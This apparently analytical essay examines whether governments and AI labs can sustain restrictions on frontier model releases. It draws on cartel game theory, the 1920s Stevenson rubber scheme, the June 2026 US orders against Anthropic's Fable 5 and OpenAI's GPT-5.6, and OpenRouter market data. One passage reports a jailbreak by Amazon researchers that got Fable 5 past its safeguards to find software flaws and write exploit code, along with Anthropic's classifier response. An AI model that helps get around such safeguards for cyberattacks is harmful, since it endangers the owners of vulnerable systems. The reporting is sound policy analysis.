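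Repetition helps less when countries can renegotiate after a breach. In the same example, a discount factor of 0.5 would sustain full cooperation among any number of countries if any cheating ended cooperation for good. But the countries would want to renegotiate, as Farrell and Maskin pointed out for repeated games in general. Once Barrett allows for this, large treaties survive mostly when they achieve little. The FAO reports simulations of a related problem, in which rich countries pay to conserve biodiversity. At most three countries could sustain cooperation when full cooperation would be worth 1,823 units to a group of twenty, but 71 could when it would be worth only 0.02 units.

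A joint AI pause for safety would resemble a climate treaty more than a cartel, because a country that refused to join would still benefit from any reduction in global risk. But far fewer countries would need to join, and in Barrett's models cooperation has better prospects in small groups.

### The Stevenson rubber scheme, 1922–1928

By 1919 Malaya, then under British rule, exported more rubber than the rest of the world combined, according to EHM's *About Rubber*. Output then outran demand and the price collapsed. British growers called for a voluntary 25 percent cut in production from November 1920 and pressed their government to make restriction compulsory. An official committee under James Stevenson at first opposed this because the Dutch, who ruled the next largest producer, would not take part. The committee changed its mind in October 1922, and the scheme began on 1 November in Malaya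 and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), according to Wueschner's *Herbert Hoover, Great Britain, and the Rubber Crisis, 1923-1926*.

According to *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*, local committees assessed each rubber estate's "standard production". An estate could export a set percentage of this amount at a low duty, and above that the duty rose until exporting was unprofitable. The percentage started at 60 and changed each quarter according to the previous quarter's average London price. If that price was at or above the target of one shilling and three pence (1s 3d) a pound, the percentage rose by 5 points, or by 10 if the price was 1s 6d or more. If the price fell below a shilling, the percentage was cut.

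The Dutch government refused to join the scheme. But British-owned estates in the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia), which produced 25 to 30 percent of the colony's output, agreed to follow the quotas voluntarily if the scheme was compulsory in Malaya and Ceylon. Most of the colony's output remained unrestricted.

The table combines the quotas in *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* with the New York prices that Wueschner gives.

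| Year | Exports allowed, as % of standard production | Average New York price, cents a pound |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 60 from November | 17.3 |
| 1923 | 60 to 65 | 29.6 |
| 1924 | 60, falling to 50 | 26.1 |
| 1925 | Rising from 50 | 72.5 |
| 1926 | 100 from February | 49.4 |
| 1927 | 60 from May | 37.8 |
| 1928 | 60 until November | 22.3 |

In 1923, the scheme's first full year, revenue rose far more for estates outside it than for those inside. A Malayan estate that sold 60 percent of its standard production at the 1923 price took in about 3 percent more than it would have by selling all of it at the 1922 price. A Dutch estate that sold everything took in 71 percent more. The scheme did not cause the whole price rise, since demand was already recovering when it began, but the Dutch estate gained more from the higher price whatever caused it.

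In 1925 the scheme raised the price of rubber far too much. American buyers had been keeping their stocks low, and then a new low-pressure tyre became popular that at first needed about two pounds more rubber than the old kind. The London price tripled from 1s 6d in January to 4s 8d in June. The export quota had fallen to 50 percent at the end of 1924 and could rise by only 10 points a quarter, so returning to full exports took more than a year.

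The United States used about three quarters of the rubber from the Far East. Herbert Hoover, its commerce secretary, attacked the scheme in public and asked Congress for $500,000 to look for new places to grow rubber. The tyre maker Harvey Firestone leased a million acres in Liberia for 99 years. These efforts added little to supply while the scheme lasted, because rubber trees take five to seven years to mature.

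Using less rubber was quicker. *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* describes an American campaign to economise on rubber, cheap tyres containing reclaimed rubber, and a redesigned low-pressure tyre that needed no more new rubber than the old kind. American consumption fell by about 25,000 tons in 1926, although the trade had expected it to rise by that amount. But reclaimed rubber was a poor substitute. According to Field (2025), in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, a tyre made entirely from it in 1940 lasted less than half as long as one made from natural rubber. The cheap tyres of 1926 and 1927 wore out early, and manufacturers sold more replacements in 1928 and 1929.

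Leo Amery, the colonial secretary, told Parliament in July 1925 that the area under rubber and rubber output had both increased in the Dutch East Indies, especially among local growers, while British exports in 1924 were below their 1922 level (Hansard, 1925). Frank and Musacchio also found that the Dutch gained market share when the British restricted output (*The International Natural Rubber Market, 1870-1930*). In 1927 an MP asked Amery whether the scheme was helping the Dutch to expand at Britain's expense. Amery replied that stable prices "must obviously benefit all producers who are not subject to restriction", but saw no reason to expect long-run harm to British interests (Hansard, *Rubber output restriction*).

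That optimism looks misplaced given when the Dutch growers planted. They seem to have responded to the price more than to the quotas, although Time magazine later wrote that they planted faster the more the British restricted production. *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* reports practically no new planting from 1920 to 1922, a little in 1923 and early 1924, and a very large amount by local growers from 1925 to 1927, after the price had risen sharply. Those later trees could not have produced much before 1930, so the extra Dutch rubber of the 1920s must have come mainly from older trees. The largest part of the leakage arrived after the scheme had ended.

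Britain removed all controls on 1 November 1928. The London rubber price that month was 8.52 pence a pound. According to a question in Hansard (1926), the scheme's founders had estimated that plantations could produce rubber for about 10 pence. By 1941 the Dutch East Indies produced more rubber than Malaya, though EHM's *The evolving political economy of Malaya's rubber development* attributes this partly to limits on new planting in Malaya.

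Outside suppliers caused only part of the price collapse. The steepest fall, from 4s 8d in December 1925 to 1s 9d in June 1926, came as Britain returned to full exports and American demand weakened. Better evidence against the scheme comes from 1927 and 1928, when Britain cut exports back to 60 percent and the average price still fell, although the end of the controls probably caused some of the 1928 drop. Still, the evidence supports the committee's first judgment that restriction without the Dutch was a bad idea.

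### When an outside model can replace a withheld one

Outside suppliers can expand faster in AI than in rubber. A rubber grower who wants to sell much more has to wait years for new trees, while an open-weight model can be in use around the world within days. Chips limit how many customers the model can serve, but the developer does not have to own them, because hosting companies worldwide can offer the same model.

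The other difference, which favours the restriction, is that an outside model may be worse than the one a lab is withholding, whereas Dutch rubber was as good as British rubber. The outsider may then gain little from the restriction. Posada studied cartels whose products differ from those of outsiders and found that free riding does not necessarily arise. A lab that gives its model away also earns nothing directly from a higher market price, so a restriction may barely change when it publishes, though it might publish sooner to win users while its rivals withhold theirs.

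A simple example shows how much the quality gap matters. Suppose that the tasks customers would pay for are spread evenly over a scale of difficulty from 0 to 100. The withheld models can do all of them. The restricted labs still sell older models, which can do everything up to 80, so the restriction removes only the tasks between 80 and 100. Leakage then depends on the best outside model:

| Hardest task the outside model can do | Leakage if older models stay on sale | Leakage if the labs withdraw them too |
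|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0% | 70% |
| 80 | 0% | 80% |
| 90 | 50% | 90% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

In the first case, an outsider replaces withheld supply only if its model is better than what the restricted labs still sell. An outsider well behind the frontier can improve for months without replacing any of that supply, then replace all of it fairly quickly. The last column suggests that outsiders weaken a broad restriction more than a narrow one, since even a mediocre outside model can replace much of what the labs have withdrawn. The June 2026 order left Anthropic's older models on sale, which limited what an outsider could replace.

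How long the restriction works depends on how the outsider improves. Suppose the outsider starts at 70 and gains 2 points a month from its own research. It passes the older models after five months, replaces half the withheld supply after ten and replaces all of it after fifteen. Suppose instead that it improves only by distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Once it reaches 80 by copying the models on sale, it has nothing better to copy. Leakage then stays at zero as long as the restriction keeps the new models' outputs away from it.

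Most outsiders probably rely partly on copying and partly on their own research. If half of the 2 points a month comes from copying, progress slows to 1 point a month once the outsider reaches 80. The outsider then replaces half the withheld supply after 15 months and all of it after 25. Withholding a model from the public therefore delays an imitator longer than a lab with strong research of its own. A limited preview would cause less delay than a complete block if the outsider could get outputs through one of the approved customers.

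Leakage also makes the labs less willing to keep withholding. In the first withholding game, each lab earned 10 when both withheld, 6 when both released and 18 when it released alone. If an outsider takes enough customers to cut the profit from joint withholding from 10 to 8, the critical discount factor rises from 0.67 to 0.83. If that profit falls to 6, the labs gain nothing from joint withholding and won't sustain it, however patient they are. This assumes that the other two profits stay the same, which is reasonable only while the outside model is clearly worse than the withheld ones.

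In the game where withholding loses money, the government needed a penalty of 14 per period to make withholding each lab's best choice. If leakage cuts a withholding lab's profit from 4 to 2, the penalty has to rise to 16. So as outside models improve, the government has to punish release more severely to maintain the restriction, even though the restriction keeps less from the public.

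## The US orders to Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026

Both restrictions of June 2026 were short, so outside suppliers had little time to catch up. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in a limited preview before its public release. The restrictions overlapped for only about five days.

### From launch to release

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

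According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the company had notified the government of the upcoming launch several times and that the government had not objected.

Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already strained. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Even before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls.

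On 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts of the next day differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An administration official said talks had already gone on for hours that morning. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, as Nolan reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

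At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

The government loosened the order in two steps. On 26 June, it sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the models, because they could vet the customers for Mythos 5 but not the public using Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew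 the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

By then, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's Sam Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June, a few hours before Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

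### Google, Meta and xAI

No request for Google, Meta or xAI to hold back a particular model seems to have become public. The administration did press Meta that month to join a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) describes Meta as the last major US developer outside the scheme. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to give the government early access. Axios reported that Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models the same week GPT-5.6 went on general sale.

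Google's case is less clear, because its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed its planned June release. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported Google was trying to improve the model's coding. eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson saying the company was also "productively engaged" with the government on testing. Testing might have added to the delay, but the coding problems are enough to explain it.

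Officials said they were restricting models according to capability. After the Anthropic order, one told Axios that other models on the market were not at Mythos's level, and that any model that reached it would have to go through the administration. A source later gave the same reason for limiting GPT-5.6, saying it had "Mythos-like" capability. If capability was the criterion, the government had no reason to restrict Meta or xAI until they built stronger models.

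### A legal order and an informal request

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Letter from the Commerce Department | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Stated penalty | Criminal and civil penalties | None in public |
| Who had access | Nobody at first; approved organisations for Mythos 5 from 26 June | About 20 approved customers |
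| Duration | 12 June to 1 July | 26 June to 9 July |

The request to OpenAI had no legal force. A White House official told Axios that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that ruled out mandatory licensing. But Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. OpenAI described a smaller government role in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback. The memo probably better reflects how much control officials had, since Altman was writing to people who would have to run the preview.

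OpenAI also knew that a refusal might lead to a binding order, because Anthropic had received one on 12 June after turning down an informal demand the same day. One person told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now defy the White House.

### Whether remote access is an export

The order to Anthropic was an "is-informed letter", a private notice to a named company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A letter takes effect immediately, whereas a new regulation normally requires public consultation.

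Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement where an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

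The second provision fits the order badly because it concerns particular countries and users, while the order covered all foreign nationals, including those from US allies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

A more basic dispute is whether a company exports anything when it lets a foreigner use a model over the internet. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". But a Fable 5 user sends prompts and receives answers, not the model's parameters or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

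Congress also seems to have thought that existing law did not cover remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because rivals can use it for distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing because the deemed-export rule already excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

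Rozenshtein also considers the argument that some of the models' answers are controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. This argument is stronger, but it supports a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on two entire models. To justify the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

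The government's case was strongest as applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the model's parameters, because the parameters are the technology itself. Its case looks weak as applied to ordinary users. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

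No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The government can therefore try to use the same power again, and the next lab to receive a letter will have to decide whether to obey before it knows whether the letter is lawful.

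### Why the labs complied and what they gave up

Anthropic obeyed the order while disputing it. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, and the company had more at stake than sales, since it had recently raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation and filed paperwork to go public. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would stop every frontier lab from releasing new models.

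OpenAI said that a short preview was the best route to a wide release, but complained that this kind of process kept its best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. After GPT-5.6 went on general sale, Altman called the process "very productive" in an interview quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). By then he had a strong reason to stay on good terms with the officials who would see OpenAI's next model.

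To get the controls lifted, Anthropic first trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic said that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong before and after the new classifier was introduced.

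For future models, the company also promised to give the government earlier access to the models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the final paragraph of Lutnick's withdrawal letter, which let Commerce reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter gave no criteria for doing so and no right of appeal.

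OpenAI's concessions are harder to establish. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions during the government's tests. The changes might have been substantial, or Altman might have been giving officials some credit.

The restriction on Anthropic therefore had effects beyond the 18 days it lasted. The government gained a say in later releases, something it could not have gained just by keeping Fable 5 off the market. So officials also have a reason to end a restriction early if a lab offers enough in return.

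### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic was already fighting the government over military use of its models when the licence letter arrived. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, responded on 24 February 2026 by giving Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its models without the limits. The judge noted that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

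Anthropic held out, and on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that defense contractors could no longer do business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so the company had to fight in two courts.

In California, Anthropic won a preliminary injunction on 26 March against the designation under section 3252 of the defense code. On 27 August the court ruled that this designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism and that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The judge found it undisputed that Anthropic had no back door into its models once the military was running them.

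The other designation, under section 4713 of the public contracts code, has survived so far. A federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause it in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). After the California ruling, the Pentagon told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reported that the majority accepted the government's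 argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

It is unclear whether this dispute led to the June order. Sacks denied any connection, but Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The later request to OpenAI suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation, because the administration also restricted a lab with which it had good relations. OpenAI was treated more gently, but it had also consulted officials for weeks and had not yet released its model.

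The Pentagon dispute made the government's threats more believable, because officials had already taken steps against Anthropic that they had never before taken against a US company. It could also have made the threats less effective, because a penalty deters a lab only if the lab can avoid it by complying. In the game where withholding loses money, a penalty of 14 per period was just enough to make a lab withhold. If a lab sees a 30 percent chance that the government will impose that penalty even if it complies, withholding saves it only 9.8 per period on average, and the lab does better by releasing.

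The dispute also shows why Anthropic might have preferred negotiating to suing over the June order. Its first court victory against the Pentagon came 27 days after Trump's announcement, which was quick for a court, but the export controls lasted 18 days.

### When one company reports another

There is good evidence that a report by Amazon researchers set off the order. Anthropic's post of 30 June links the two. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon first told Anthropic about the weakness. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call scheduled for another reason, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that models from other labs raised the same worries. Amazon has declined to discuss the conversations. A source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's opinion beforehand, but this is less certain. Axios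 reported that at least five other companies also called officials, but did not name them.

The researchers had prompted Fable 5 so that it found flaws in software despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks and found that several weaker ones could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the exploit code.

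Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside experts reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, according to AP (2026). Sacks, by contrast, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Officials might have had other intelligence, but on the public evidence Anthropic seems to have been right about this weakness.

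Amazon had several interests in the outcome. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, GeekWire reported, so it stood to lose money if the order did lasting damage. But Amazon's cloud platform was also one of the ways customers could get the GPT-5.6 preview, according to Quartz (2026), and Amazon loses less when customers switch between labs if it sells access to both labs' models. Amazon also runs a lot of infrastructure that hackers would like to attack. On balance, its investment makes it hard to believe that it wanted to sabotage Anthropic.

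The next company to report a weakness might have a simpler motive. Governments need such reports because rivals and business partners have the skills and the incentive to test frontier models, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has an operating budget of only $15 million, according to Axios. In Stigler's terms, outside reports raise the chance of detection. But a company has less reason to report weaknesses in its own models or in those of a partner it depends on. Many security experts think every current model can be jailbroken in some way. If so, a government that acts on every report will restrict the labs that other companies most want to report, which are not necessarily the labs with the most dangerous models.

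This would weaken enforcement in two ways. A lab could face a restriction that its rivals avoid, even though their models have the same weakness. Labs might also let fewer outsiders test their models if a finding could lead to a shutdown within a day. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gave a related warning that labs might become less open with the government.

An obvious safeguard is to run the same test on comparable models before restricting one of them. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One of its four criteria is how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools allow. If Anthropic's comparisons were accurate, the Amazon finding would have scored low on that criterion.

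### Whether either lab could have defected

Anthropic's clearest chance to defect came before the licence letter. For a few hours on 12 June the government had only made a demand, and Anthropic kept both models on sale. After the letter, it shut them down in under five hours. Anthropic complied only when it faced a legal threat, as one would expect if withholding the models was losing it money.

Anthropic added about 50 organisations to the earlier Mythos list, which might count as a smaller defection. But it told officials about them, and it is unclear whether it had ever promised to stick to the approved list.

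OpenAI could have released its model generally on any day of the preview, since the model was finished and no legal order prohibited its release. By waiting, it lost 13 days of general sales. Suppose an immediate release would have risked a 19-day shutdown like Anthropic's, and each day's sales were worth the same. Releasing at once would then have lost fewer sales on average than waiting if the chance of a shutdown was below 13/19, or about 68 percent. If the preview brought in a quarter of normal sales, that threshold falls to 51 percent. So OpenAI either thought a shutdown quite likely or feared something worse than lost sales, such as prosecution or a long dispute with the government while it was considering a public share offering.

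Each lab also had a period in which its rival was free to sell and it was not:

- **12 to 26 June:** Anthropic could not sell its new models. OpenAI was free, but GPT-5.6 was not yet out, so its best product on general sale was the older GPT-5.5.
- **1 to 9 July:** Anthropic had Fable 5 back on general sale, while OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 only to approved customers.

Anthropic was better placed to gain. It included Fable 5 in most of its paid plans until 7 July, for up to half of a customer's weekly usage, after which customers needed credits to use it. The offer was probably meant partly to make up for the shutdown, but it also gave people a reason to try Fable 5 just before GPT-5.6 arrived. Anthropic had also released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Usage data would be needed to determine how many customers either lab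 won.

OpenAI's behavior in those eight days is the best evidence about why the labs complied. In both versions of the game without penalties, a lab whose rival has released wants to release too. OpenAI's main rival was back on the market from 1 July, but OpenAI still waited for the government. It can't have been protecting an arrangement with Anthropic, because the joint withholding had already ended. The wait was short and OpenAI expected it to end soon, so we can't infer much about whether it would have held back for six months.

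Both labs had withheld models by choice before June. According to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, Anthropic kept its first Mythos model to selected partners in April, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security teams. A lab may therefore accept a limited release for a specialised model it considers dangerous, but need pressure to limit a general product that millions of people would pay for.

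By the end of June, it was also unclear whether the government would keep the restrictions in place. Sacks had defended the order to Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI he warned that restricting access put Trump's pro-innovation strategy at risk, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Politicians in France and Britain were using the shutdown to argue that their countries relied too much on American AI. If the restrictions had gone on for months, officials might have dropped them before either lab stopped complying.

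## What customers and Chinese labs did during the restrictions

On Monday 15 June, three days after Fable 5 was shut down, the Chinese lab Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that is good at coding. GLM-5.2 gained a lot of users over the next two weeks, but it probably took more of them from other Chinese labs than from Anthropic. While Fable 5 was off the market, many commentators said that the US government was handing Anthropic's customers to China. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 percent on the day of the launch, and Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes Z.ai's claim that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment".

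### Weekly traffic on OpenRouter

Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of AI models. It publishes how many tokens, or fragments of text, each model processes. An online study, *Quantitative Analysis*, used this data to calculate each company's share of traffic in June. The last row of the table is the sum of the study's figures for the five Chinese labs.

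| Share of tokens, % | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change after 9–15 June, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.6 | −3.1 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.5 | +1.6 |
| Google | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.3 | −1.4 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9 | 24.5 | 22.1 | −2.4 |
| MiniMax | 12.0 | 15.6 | 11.3 | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.6 | 13.2 | 10.6 | −2.6 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3 | 14.3 | 15.1 | +0.8 |
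| Five Chinese labs together | 66.8 | 67.6 | 65.8 | −1.8 |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the 3.1 points that Anthropic lost after the week of 9 June. This is doubtful because DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent together lost 9.3 points over the same period, more than GLM gained, and the five Chinese labs' combined share fell slightly. The eight companies' shares add up to almost 100 percent in the week of 9 June but only 95.2 percent in the last week. Even if the rest went to other Chinese labs, the Chinese total would have risen by only about three points.

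The choice of starting week also exaggerates Anthropic's loss. Fable 5 launched on 9 June and raised Anthropic's share from 19.1 to 20.7 percent, so about half of the later fall reversed that increase. Anthropic's traffic rose from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before the launch to 5.95 trillion in launch week, and was 5.6 trillion in the last week of June.

GLM's starting share of zero is also wrong, apparently because the table counts only GLM-5.2. The older GLM-5.1 was processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2 percent of all traffic. With both versions included, GLM's share rose from about 1.3 percent in the week of 9 June to about 7 percent two weeks later.

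The daily figures are more informative. After Fable 5 was shut down on the evening of Friday, 12 June, GLM's traffic fell to 42 billion tokens on Saturday and was still only 50 billion on Monday. It should have risen that weekend if Fable 5's users had moved straight to GLM. Traffic then jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 first appeared in the data, and to 600 billion on Wednesday, when Z.ai published the model's files. The timing suggests that the increase was due more to the new model than to the shutdown, though some Fable 5 users might have been waiting for a good replacement and taken the first one that came out.

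Chinese models had also been gaining for months. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the combined OpenRouter share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 percent in January to 33 percent in June, or about one point a week. In the table above, their combined share fell from 33.0 percent in the week before Fable 5 launched to 29.4 percent three weeks later, or 1.2 points a week. If both sources counted in the same way, the American labs lost share only slightly faster during the restrictions than before them.

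Developers had a strong financial reason to switch long before June. Gordon reports that Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48. The percentage saved per task can be smaller than the percentage saved per token, because models differ in how many tokens they use. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000.

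OpenRouter is also an unusual part of the market. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) warns that its figures exclude usage on a provider's own platform, so they miss a company that buys Claude directly from Anthropic. It also warns that tokens do not measure users or spending. Tunguz calculates in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* that 84 percent of OpenRouter's tokens go to models below the state of the art, but Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) finds that premium models still take most of the money because they cost 10 to 30 times as much. Developers who use a marketplace like this can switch models easily, so they probably react to a shutdown more than the average customer does.

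Customers also switch models quickly. By mid-September, GLM-5.2 had dropped out of OpenRouter's ten most-used models. GLM 5.3 Flash, an inexpensive newer model from Z.ai, was fourth, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was first. Seven of the ten were Chinese, and none was a Claude model.

### A comparison that would isolate the effect

OpenRouter could answer the question much better with its records of individual accounts. It could match each developer who used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with one who had spent a similar amount on Anthropic's models in May but had not tried Fable 5. GLM-5.2 was available to both groups at the same price, so its launch should affect them about equally. The effect of the shutdown would be how much more the Fable 5 users moved to Chinese models than the other group did.

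The main flaw is that people who try a new model within three days are more likely to try the next one too. Data from an earlier Chinese launch could help correct for this. Suppose the share of spending on Chinese models rose by 9 points among Fable 5 users and by 6 points in the matched group, and that after the earlier launch, early adopters had moved 2 points further than everyone else. The shutdown would then account for only 1 point of the 3-point difference. OpenRouter could also follow both groups after 1 July to see whether the Fable 5 users came back.

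This method would not work for GPT-5.6, because almost nobody had used the model before the government limited it. Customers who might have bought it in late June kept what they had or bought something else, and usage records cannot be used to tell them apart from other customers.

### What companies bought

Company spending shows even less sign of a move to China. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, which tracks what its business customers spend on AI. In July, the share of these businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5 percent, the largest gain of any supplier, and the share paying OpenAI rose by 0.2 points to 39.7 percent. The share paying for platforms that host open-weight models was 6.1 percent, up from 4.5 percent in January.

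Some switching could be missing from these numbers. A company that kept its Claude subscription but moved half its work to GLM-5.2 would still count as an Anthropic customer. Ramp's figures are also about American businesses, while the order to Anthropic targeted foreigners, who had more reason to worry about losing access again.

Ramp found that even after Fable 5 returned, it made up only 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of the money they spent there. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, argues that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. If so, most customers didn't need Fable 5 and had little reason to look for a replacement during the shutdown. The research firm Forrester reached a similar conclusion from the timing, since companies had only three days to build anything around Fable 5. A longer limit on GPT-5.6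 might have mattered more, because its Sol version made up 25 percent of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI.

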